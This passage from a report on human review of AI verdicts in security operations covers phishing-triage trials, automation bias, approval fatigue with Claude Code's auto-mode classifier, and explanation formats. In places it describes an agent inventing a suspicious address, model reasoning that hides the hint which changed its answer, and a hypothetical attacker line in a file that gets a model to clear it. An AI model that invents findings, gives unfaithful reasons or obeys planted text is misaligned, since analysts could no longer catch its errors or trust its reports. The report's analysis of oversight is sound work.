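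A system can involve a person at different points depending on its verdict. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to examine emails that employees have reported as suspicious. It closes the alert if it classifies the report as a false alarm, but leaves the case open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. An analyst therefore sees the malicious verdicts before anyone acts on them, but may never see the benign ones.

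### Microsoft's randomised trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. He assigned them at random to three groups:

- Control (52 analysts) received emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 analysts) received the emails that the agent judged malicious first. They saw each verdict and a short rationale.
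- Blind (59 analysts) received emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not change an answer once given. They worked from screenshots, message text, lists of links and sanitised attachments. Bono paid them between $35 and $85 for a good-faith attempt, depending on how they ranked for speed and accuracy combined.

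The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to find out how analysts handle them. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a benign verdict (a planted miss) and one harmless email with a malicious verdict (a planted false alarm). He gave each planted miss a plausible agent rationale. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the reasoning for a genuine one. The other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless, had correct verdicts.

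The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute. This compares Aware analysts reading only the emails that the agent flagged with Control analysts reading everything. For the Aware group, the rate is

(share of flagged emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst confirms) ÷ minutes per flagged email

and for the Control group it is

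(share of all emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst catches) ÷ minutes per email.

When about 12% of emails are malicious and the agent makes no errors, Control analysts see one attack in every eight or nine emails, while every email Aware analysts open is an attack. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping benign emails and 17% to seeing the verdicts and explanations. The gain falls to about 5 times if the agent's precision is 80%, and to 3.1 times if, in addition, 20% of emails are malicious.

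Neither formula includes the agent's recall, the share of attacks it flags. An agent that flagged the ten most blatant attacks out of 120 and closed the other 110 would score at least as well on this measure as one that flagged all 120. The 6.5 is therefore a good measure of how productively analysts spend their time, but it doesn't count the attacks that the agent closes and no analyst reads.

Bono measured recall separately. With an agent that makes no errors, analysts who read only flagged emails caught 88% of attacks, compared with 79% for Control. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, they caught 70%. After he adjusted for differences in experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because his research question was whether recall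 would stay within about 3 points of the manual result, and the reported p-value of 0.497 is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 15 points to a gain of roughly 8.

The assumption that the agent makes no errors is also weak, because it rests on only eleven malicious emails. An agent with a true recall of 76% would get all eleven right about one time in twenty. In internal measurements on larger samples, Microsoft found precision and recall near 80%, so the 5-fold and 3-fold figures are better guides than the 6.5-fold figure.

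### Did analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

The trial's most useful results concern what analysts did with each kind of verdict.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct malicious verdict | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Planted false alarm | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Correct benign verdict | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
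| Planted miss | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Bono says in the abstract that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", and in the discussion extends this to the agent's verdicts in general. The last row contradicts the broader claim, because analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict were almost three times as likely to let an attack through.

Even the narrower claim rests on one planted false alarm per person. With 56 people in one group and 52 in the other, a 6-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +25 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the effect for planted misses. Aware analysts also accepted more than half of the planted false alarms. These emails were evidently hard to judge, since nearly half of the analysts who saw no verdict also called them malicious.

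Bono's other evidence against rubber-stamping is that Aware analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than Control analysts. But most of the malicious emails in the Aware queue were in the first five positions, while Control analysts saw them throughout, and people often work more slowly at the start of an unfamiliar task. Comparing the Aware group with the Blind group, which had the same order without the verdicts, could help show whether the order explains the extra time, but the published timing table includes only Aware and Control.

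The trial's conditions may also have made analysts more careful than they would be at work. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign verdicts were correct. Few SOCs have accuracy figures this good for their own alerts, and an analyst who knows that one in five malicious verdicts is wrong has a reason to check them. Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the trial supports the way the product already operates, but he publishes the error rates that let readers question his advice.

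### Should anyone read the emails the agent closed?

That advice is to keep emails with benign verdicts from analysts. Bono argues that analysts mostly agree with these verdicts, so reading the emails takes time and adds little protection. But this assumes that analysts would see the verdict while they read. A team could instead use blind review, where analysts read the emails without seeing the verdict.

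If an agent with 80% precision and recall reviews 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, it flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly, and closes the other 880. Of those 880, 856 are harmless and 24 are attacks. The following results apply the trial's error rates to the closed emails.

| Policy for the 880 closed emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
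| Nobody reads them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts read them and see the verdict | 13 | 120 | about 27 hours |
| Analysts read them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | about 35 hours |

The hours depend on how the paper's timing table is read, because it appears to mix units. Its columns are labelled as seconds per email. For the Aware group, the table gives 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus", but an average can't be higher than both of its parts. Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 come to 50, so the first two figures are probably minutes per email and the last is minutes for all 25. The Control figures (1.9, 2.4 and 56.9) fit the same reading. Reading the last column as seconds per email would give about 12 and 14 hours instead of 27 and 35.

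Hiding the verdict catches seven more attacks but adds 180 false alarms, about 26 for each extra attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed attack costs. Suppose an analyst's time costs $60 an hour and each false alarm costs $20 to sort out. Showing the verdict then costs $1,620 in analyst time and $2,400 in false alarms, or about $310 for each attack caught. Hiding it costs $8,100 in total, which is $4,080 more, or about $580 for each of the seven extra attacks caught.

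A team should leave the emails closed if a miss costs less than about $310 on average, show analysts the verdict if a miss costs between $310 and $580, and hide the verdict if a miss costs more. With 12 and 14 hours, the boundaries would be about $240 and $530, so the confusion over units hardly changes the answer.

The average cost of a missed phishing email could plausibly fall on either side of these boundaries. The employee who reported the email already suspects it, so the danger is mainly to colleagues who received the same message. If one missed email in 100 leads to a $20,000 account takeover, a miss costs $200 on average and Bono's advice is right. If one in ten does, a miss costs $2,000 on average, and the team should have someone read the closed emails without seeing the verdict. An organisation that handles large payments by email might reach a different answer from a school.

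In the trial, Bono gave analysts four points for correctly calling an email malicious and one point for correctly calling an email benign. To maximize her score, an analyst should call an email malicious whenever she thinks the chance is above 20%. The 300 false alarms may partly reflect this incentive. Analysts in a SOC that discourages false alarms might produce fewer of them but miss more attacks.

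The planted misses were also attacks that the real agent had caught. The attacks it does miss are probably harder to spot, and people may miss them for the same reasons. People would therefore probably catch a smaller share of real misses than the 20 of 24 planted ones they caught, which favours leaving the emails closed.

Human review of all 1,000 emails is also a poor standard of comparison. At the Control group's 79% recall, analysts would catch about 95 of the 120 attacks in about 39 hours. Analysts who read only the flagged emails would confirm about 84, in perhaps seven hours at the fivefold rate. Of the 36 attacks the combination misses, the agent closes 24, and analysts dismiss the other 12 after the agent correctly flags them as malicious. A team that wants fewer misses could start with those 12 by requiring a second opinion before anyone dismisses a malicious verdict.

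Microsoft is extending the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, in preview, and cites the agent's results in controlled evaluations. None of the figures above applies to an impossible-travel alert, because the evidence is different, a missed attack may immediately give an intruder a working account, and analysts may be better or worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

### How often people follow wrong advice

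How strongly a wrong verdict sways people varies a good deal between studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again two weeks later with an AI system's advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The researchers cite comparable rates of 6% to 11% from other medical specialties.

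The 29-point gap in Microsoft's trial covers only cases where the software is wrong, while a rate like 7% also depends on how often the software is wrong when the expert was right. The smaller figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a milder effect.

The pathology experiment is also relevant to veto windows, because the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Under time pressure, they relied more heavily on the advice and made larger errors, though they didn't switch to wrong answers more often. More experienced experts relied on the advice less. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on automation when time was short. A team that sets a five-minute veto window shouldn't assume that its analysts will judge as well as they would in fifteen minutes.

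Studies disagree about whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. Ziadeh and Knoche found that even among studies of systems that recommend a single option, one reported automation bias in domain experts and another did not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. But they had volunteered for the survey and the academy selects its students, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

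Expertise alone did not stop the professional analysts in Microsoft's trial, who were judging real emails, from following wrong benign verdicts. Analysts may also have less reason to stay careful in live work than in the trial, where one benign verdict in 20 was wrong. Among the 880 closed emails, the figure would be about one in 37. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

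The effort of correcting a suggestion also affects whether people correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether the figure was correct. The workers believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and included deliberate errors. Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to enter the value were less likely to correct wrong suggestions.

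People who had to enter a value accepted more wrong suggestions, as the safety report says. But they rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though accuracy didn't differ in a regression that included other factors. The extra effort seems to have discouraged people from rejecting suggestions, right or wrong. That is harmless when the two errors are equally serious, but not when accepting a wrong suggestion means missing an attack.

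Some security products make changing an automated decision more work than leaving it in place. When an analyst changes a verdict by Microsoft's phishing agent, she is asked to explain why, but she can leave the verdict unchanged without writing anything. The explanation is useful for later review. A team could collect it without favoring either choice by asking for a short reason in both cases, though analysts would have to type more.

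Beck and colleagues also tested two remedies: a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers, and a run of three wrong suggestions at the start, which might have been expected to put people on guard. Neither made a meaningful difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, though fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes. Every group saw AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

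### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

An analyst who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some of the best measurements of it come from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it requests permission first. Each approval is a security decision, since a command may delete a database or send a password outside the company.

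Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic points out that users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it seems dangerous.

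Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers were a weak second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

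The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer or analyst at work, because the test environment contained none of their own code and a bad command couldn't harm them. Anthropic also sells the product. An analyst whose job is to decide whether to isolate a server will probably read the request more closely than someone who wants to get back to programming. Still, the decline after 50 requests is a warning for any team that expects an analyst to approve actions all day.

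Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because a model graded the harm.

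The classifier's error rate depends on the cases. Anthropic's engineering article reports three tests:

| Test cases | Error | Fast first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

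The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions the first flags. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

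In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a command as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of changes, and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A security agent could make the same mistake if an analyst asked it to "deal with" a compromised account and it revoked every credential the account had ever used.

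Two parts of the design would carry over to a SOC. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's commentary, so a persuasive justification from the agent can't get a command approved. And if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People then receive a few requests that are likely to be unusual, rather than hundreds of routine ones.

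Anthropic says that someone who reads every command closely may be worse off with auto mode's classifier, and it still recommends that people check actions on important production systems themselves. A SOC that keeps manual approval for server isolation should therefore find out whether its analysts read the requests closely. It can occasionally plant a harmless request that an attentive analyst should refuse, and count the refusals.

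### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst can also read the evidence and record her own verdict before she sees the software's. If the two match, the case moves on. If not, she looks again and keeps her verdict, changes it or passes the case to a colleague. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can rely on the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that review code for security flaws, summarises earlier research as showing that such functions reduce over-reliance in people.

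Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested 130 people with two well-known brain teasers. People who worked alone answered 33% correctly. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start answered 49% correctly, and those who answered first and could consult it afterwards reached 67%. The last group got only 38% right on its first attempt, so nearly all of its advantage came from the second attempt.

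The advice in this experiment was always correct, so it doesn't show that committing first helps people to resist bad advice. People who had tried the puzzle first sent ChatGPT twice as many questions in total (52 compared with 26), and may have done better simply because they used good advice more. With an unreliable adviser, asking more questions could do harm, so committing first might have the opposite effect to the one a worried SOC manager wants. The pathology experts in Rosbach's experiment had also judged every image alone beforehand, and some of them still abandoned correct answers.

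The time required is easier to estimate. Suppose analysts record their own answers on the 880 closed emails before seeing the agent's verdicts. Their first answers would resemble the Control group's, with 20 attacks caught and 300 false alarms after 35 hours. All 320 of those answers would conflict with the agent's benign verdicts. Rechecking these emails for 2.4 minutes each would take another 13 hours, for a total of 48.

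The value of those hours depends on which answers the analysts change. If they defer to the agent on half of the 320, as often when they were right as when they were wrong, they catch 10 attacks with 150 false alarms. That is worse than showing them the verdict from the start, which catches 13 attacks with 120 false alarms in 27 hours. If they drop 80% of their mistaken suspicions and only 20% of their correct ones, they catch 16 attacks with 60 false alarms, which is better on both counts. Neither the phishing trial nor the brain-teaser experiment measured which answers people changed.

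Having an analyst record her own judgment before she sees the system's is hard to justify for a long queue of reported emails, but much easier to justify for rare actions where a mistake is expensive. When wrongly isolating a server costs $100,000, a few more minutes of her time are worth spending, unless the attack is spreading so fast that those minutes matter. The method also records how often she is wrong without help, and the team needs that error rate to work out when her review is worth waiting for.

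## Giving the reviewer evidence that can be checked

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts saw each verdict with a short rationale, and 46% of them accepted a planted verdict that missed a phishing email. The rationale was plausible and the error was visible only in the email itself, so rereading the rationale wouldn't have helped. How well a reviewer does depends partly on what evidence the system gives her and how long it takes to check.

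### Four things called transparency

People use "transparency" to mean at least four things. A system that judged the Lisbon–Warsaw sign-ins benign, for example, could show what it did, what evidence it used, its stated reasons for the decision, and how confident it was.

| What the reviewer sees | Example | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Searched the sign-in log and the VPN list, but never opened the audit log | Software that records each search | Whether these were the right searches |
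| What evidence it used | The VPN list, with the Warsaw address on it | The network team's own records | Whether other evidence points the other way |
| Why it says it decided | "The employee was using the company VPN" | The model | Whether this reason produced the verdict |
| How sure it is | 92% | The model | Whether 92% of such verdicts are right |

A model's account may not mention that it skipped a search. If separate software records the searches, the reviewer can see which ones the model ran, and the model can't change that record. A reviewer who has only the model's reason and percentage has no independent evidence to check them against.

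Evidence also has to be easy to check. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that automation defeats its purpose if verifying the output takes more effort than solving the case by hand. They use "verifiability" to mean whether an analyst can confirm information herself without redoing the work.

Suppose an investigation takes M minutes by hand. With the system, an analyst spends R minutes waiting for the output and reading it, then V minutes checking it. She rejects a share q of the outputs and redoes those cases by hand. The system saves time only if

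R + V + q × M < M

which is the same as

R + V < (1 − q) × M.

For a 15-minute case, an analyst can spend up to 13.5 minutes reading and checking if she rejects one output in ten, or up to 7.5 minutes if she rejects half.

A team can make this test much easier to pass by setting V to zero, so the check also has to be one that a wrong output would fail. Rereading a rationale takes seconds, but a wrong rationale can be as convincing as a right one. Checking whether the Warsaw address is on the VPN list also takes seconds, and it gives a definite answer.

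### An AI companion in a university SOC

Banstola's team spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral researchers worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts. They built a language-model agent, the Companion, around the routine they had learned, and offered it to other analysts for the last four months. Most of the analysts were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. The managers limited access to more experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months.

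An analyst gives the Companion a ticket number, which identifies the SOC's record of one alert. The Companion looks up the outside address in reputation services, which list known malicious sites, and searches the SOC's logs for the internal network address that contacted it. It identifies which device held that internal address at the time and who owns the device. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.

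All the Companion's tools are read-only. It can't close a ticket, lock an account or isolate a machine, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. The models run on a computer inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses stay within the university.

The researchers then compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed for 108 tickets. Six analysts used the Companion, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

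### What the screenshots changed

The first version reported its lookups as text. Analysts wouldn't accept the text even when it was correct, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then added a browser that opens the page behind each lookup and captures a screenshot for the draft. The model produces only text, so it can make up a sentence about a reputation service but can't make up a screenshot of the service's page.

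Analysts put three tickets through the Companion in the four weeks before this change and 105 in the nine weeks after it. In the last four weeks of the tracking period, the Companion handled about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

Three tickets are far too few to compare how analysts treated drafts before and after. The growth in use is more convincing, but the screenshots may not explain all of it. Analysts were also getting used to the tool, and use rose again after the researchers introduced a new report layout in July.

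Even if the screenshots caused most of the growth, they may have done so by saving analysts clerical work rather than by making the drafts easier to verify. Analysts at this SOC had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the new feature spared them that task whether or not they looked at the pictures. They kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets, which fits both explanations. One way to tell them apart would be to plant a screenshot that contradicts the draft and count how many analysts notice.

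A screenshot also can't show that the system looked up the right thing. One alert was about a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless service that tells users their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a page about one example. The Companion looked up that example and reported the malware as though it were on the computer, even though it had noted in its own draft that it found no matching activity there. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. To catch the mistake, an analyst had to ask what connected the page to the computer.

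### What analysts kept and what they threw out

| Part of the draft | Tickets in which it survived, of 108 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Analysts copied the Companion's draft almost word for word in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63 and wrote their own report in 10. The most common partial edit, in 20 tickets, was to paste in nearly the whole draft and change only the recommendation, which suggests that these analysts wanted the Companion's investigation but made the decision themselves.

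The 69% overstates how often analysts accepted the Companion's recommended actions, because 38 of the tickets had a benign draft verdict and so no action to reject. In the other 70, where the verdict was uncertain or malicious, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or 51%. They replaced the remaining 34 recommendations with no action. In two of those cases, someone had already taken the recommended action.

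The published counts also imply that analysts closed all 38 tickets the Companion had drafted as benign with that same verdict, because they chose a more serious verdict than the Companion's in only two tickets, both drafted as uncertain. Nobody independently rechecked the 38 benign verdicts. They may well all have been correct, since real attacks are rare, but wrong benign verdicts are the ones that misled professional analysts in the planted-error trial.

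### Why "uncertain" usually became "benign"

The Companion's verdict was uncertain in 40 tickets. Analysts closed 26 of these as benign and left 12 as uncertain. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule that looks for connections to Cloudflare tunnels.

A Cloudflare tunnel makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. By default, the tunnel gets a web address made of four random words, and the rule raises an alert when a device on the network connects to such an address. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, so in many companies the connection would be suspicious. At a university, though, students use tunnels to show each other their projects. The analysts knew this, but none of the tools available to the Companion contained that information, so better reasoning wouldn't have helped it much.

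Local knowledge of this kind is a base rate. It makes a harmless explanation likely for tunnel alerts in general, but it doesn't establish who runs the tunnel in a particular alert. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed at a university has good reason to use a tunnel. Other people also can't easily check knowledge that is only in an analyst's head. "Tunnels are normal here" might be based on 50 cases that students explained or on 50 that analysts closed without asking the students.

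A team can write the knowledge down where the system can use it, preferably as a count of confirmed cases. A blanket rule can be dangerous. One analyst told the Companion that no address ending in the university's own domain was malicious, but a university web server that an intruder had taken over would also have that ending.

In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Some had probably resolved the doubt with something they knew. Others may have wanted a tidy report, since a ticket that ends in "uncertain" invites questions. Either way, someone who reads the report six months later will see a confident finding, with no sign of the Companion's doubt or of whether the analyst resolved it. A one-line explanation of what resolved the doubt would let readers tell the two cases apart.

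### Why reuse does not show accuracy

The analysts who accepted or rejected the drafts had read them first, so their reports are not an independent check on the Companion. If a draft misled an analyst, her report repeats the mistake and the study counts it as successful reuse. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

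Layout also seems to affect reuse. The researchers scored how much of each draft's wording survived. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median was 69.8% for the 38 tickets that ran under the original default instructions and 94.2% for the 15 that ran under a revised version, which changed the layout but not the investigation. Tickets were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so other differences may have contributed. Still, reuse can rise this much when the facts are presented differently, so it is a poor measure of whether they are right.

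The number of disagreements doesn't measure the number of errors either. In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers judge only one, the password-stealer case, to be a clear mistake by the Companion. The other six were judgment calls, and four involved traffic that the firewall had already blocked. A blocked attack is malicious if the verdict describes the sender's intent, but many analysts would close the ticket because there is nothing left to do.

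The most worrying error was in a tunnel ticket, where the Companion named a tunnel address as suspicious although it appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. Nothing in the draft distinguished the address from a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is only one example, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message of any kind in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

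The evidence on time savings is also weaker than it looks. The three main users had median closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, the first estimated that closing a ticket manually took about 15 minutes, the second 10 to 20, and the third 8 for a routine ticket or 20 to 30 for a complex one. The researchers put the saving at 30–50%. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was, but the manual times are only estimates. The first two analysts probably saved time, while the third may have saved none on routine tickets. The closing times also include the Companion's own run, so a fast one leaves little time for checking.

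### Better judgment or just more agreement

An explanation can make a reviewer more accurate without making her better at catching errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system is right 90% of the time and each case has only two possible verdicts.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct verdict | 80% | 90% |
| Accepts a wrong verdict | 40% | 60% |
| Final decisions that are correct | 78% | 85% |
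| Wrong verdicts accepted, per 100 cases | 4 | 6 |

The explanation here only persuades the analyst to agree with the system more often, whether or not it is right. Her accuracy improves because the system is usually right, but she also lets through 50% more errors. If those errors are missed attacks, the team may be worse off at 85% accuracy than at 78%. To show whether an explanation improves judgment, a study has to report acceptance separately for correct and incorrect output, as the planted-error trials do.

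In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

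One format showed confidence as bars and shading. Another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual, described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list. Some counterfactuals had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar with a written rationale one click away.

| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) |
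|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Better accuracy came with more effort. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated their workload about 21 points higher with the counterfactual format than with the confidence display. With the hybrid, they rated it 12 points higher but took less than a second longer per alert. Rajhans recommends showing a short summary first and letting analysts open the detail, with separate places for what the system concluded, why, and what would change the conclusion. This advice is sensible, but the experiment gives it only modest support.

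Each accuracy figure is based on 96 judgments, because 24 people each judged four alerts per format. They gave about 17 more correct answers with the hybrid than with the confidence display, and about four more than with the counterfactual. The smaller difference was not statistically significant. Rajhans calls the sample small and the recommendations preliminary.

The statistics are also hard to reconcile with the design. Rajhans reports an F statistic of 18.42 for accuracy. This statistic compares the differences between formats with the random variation in people's scores. But someone who judges four alerts can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If chance affected each answer independently, the published averages would give an F of about 3, barely above the threshold for significance. An F of 18 would require participants within each format to have almost identical scores.

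Rajhans's "trust calibration" is a score on a questionnaire about trust in automation. It measures how much people trust the system, not whether the system deserves it, so someone who completely trusted a useless system would get the highest score. Trust and accuracy rose in the same order across the four explanation formats. This could be because the higher-scoring formats improved judgment, or because they mainly persuaded people to accept recommendations that were mostly right. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right or how people responded when it was wrong. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the formats was better than no explanation.

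The participants changed their first answer more often with the hybrid (23%) than with the confidence display (12%). This shows that the explanations influenced them, but some changes could have been from right to wrong. Rajhans also found that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. They report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and gave evidence. If analysts behave this way, a vendor could win their trust by improving a mediocre detector's explanations instead of its accuracy.

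The interviews only weakly support such a broad claim. The clearest example is an analyst who said that 60% accurate information could still save time about 60% of the time, and that the team would learn from experience when to rely on it. This reasoning leaves out what happens the other 40% of the time. It also depends on analysts finding out about their mistakes, which they rarely do after wrongly closing an alert. The researchers recruited partly through participants' referrals, and they recorded what people said about explanations, not how people acted when explanations were wrong.

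Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They based it on trust scores they assigned to interview responses, so it is a hypothesis about trust and does not measure accuracy.

The interviews are more useful for understanding what analysts would do with an explanation. Several wanted a short account of what happened and what to do next, and ignored long explanations during triage. One SOC manager said a percentage would mean more "if I have some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the logs or past incidents behind it. People who wrote reports for others wanted to know which model had produced a finding, when, and with what settings. Much of what they all wanted was information they could check. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity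 Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with a similar finding, that analysts prefer explanations with context that helps them verify an alert.

### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

Analysts may not use what they ask for in interviews. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that Sandia National Laboratories added to the systems of a working team of 11 analysts. A classifier labeled files such as PDFs as malicious or not, and the tool listed the ten features that contributed most to each result. Software recorded whether analysts opened the list.

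Over 79 days the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the team promoted 17 of them to events that needed more investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation in two of the nine events before the new tool arrived, and the new explanation in two of the eight events afterwards. The researchers found no improvement in decision accuracy, and only one analyst answered their survey about trust.

Seventeen events are too few to show that explanations don't work. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict, so there was hardly any room for improvement. The tool was also in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues think there was a more basic problem. The analysts had several detectors, which often disagreed, and they had the file itself. Finding out why one detector had reached its verdict was a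 slow way to decide whether the file was dangerous. Explanations were more useful to the people who maintained the classifier, because their job was to find its mistakes.

Lists of influential features can also be unreliable. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) tested several methods for producing them on three security tasks. The methods often identified different features as influential, and they could give high importance to irrelevant ones. An analyst might therefore see a different reason for the same verdict if her vendor switched methods. Ndichu and colleagues see more promise in counterfactuals, because these suggest what to investigate next. For example, an analyst who reads "This alert would be benign if the second device were registered" can check the device register.

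### When the stated reason is not the real one

One analyst at the university said they would need to see "the pathway" to the Companion's conclusion to trust it more. A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, but that account may leave out what changed its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly downloadable reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are often all that a reader sees. The rates depend on the method used to classify the reasoning, and results from exam questions may not apply to security alerts.

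In a SOC, an attacker could supply the hint by writing in a file that the IT department has approved it. The model might clear the file because of that line but give a known sender as the reason. If the sender is known, an analyst who checks the stated reason will find it true and still miss the attack. A rationale is useful as a list of claims to check, but the team also needs a record of what the model read.

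### A decision report for one alert

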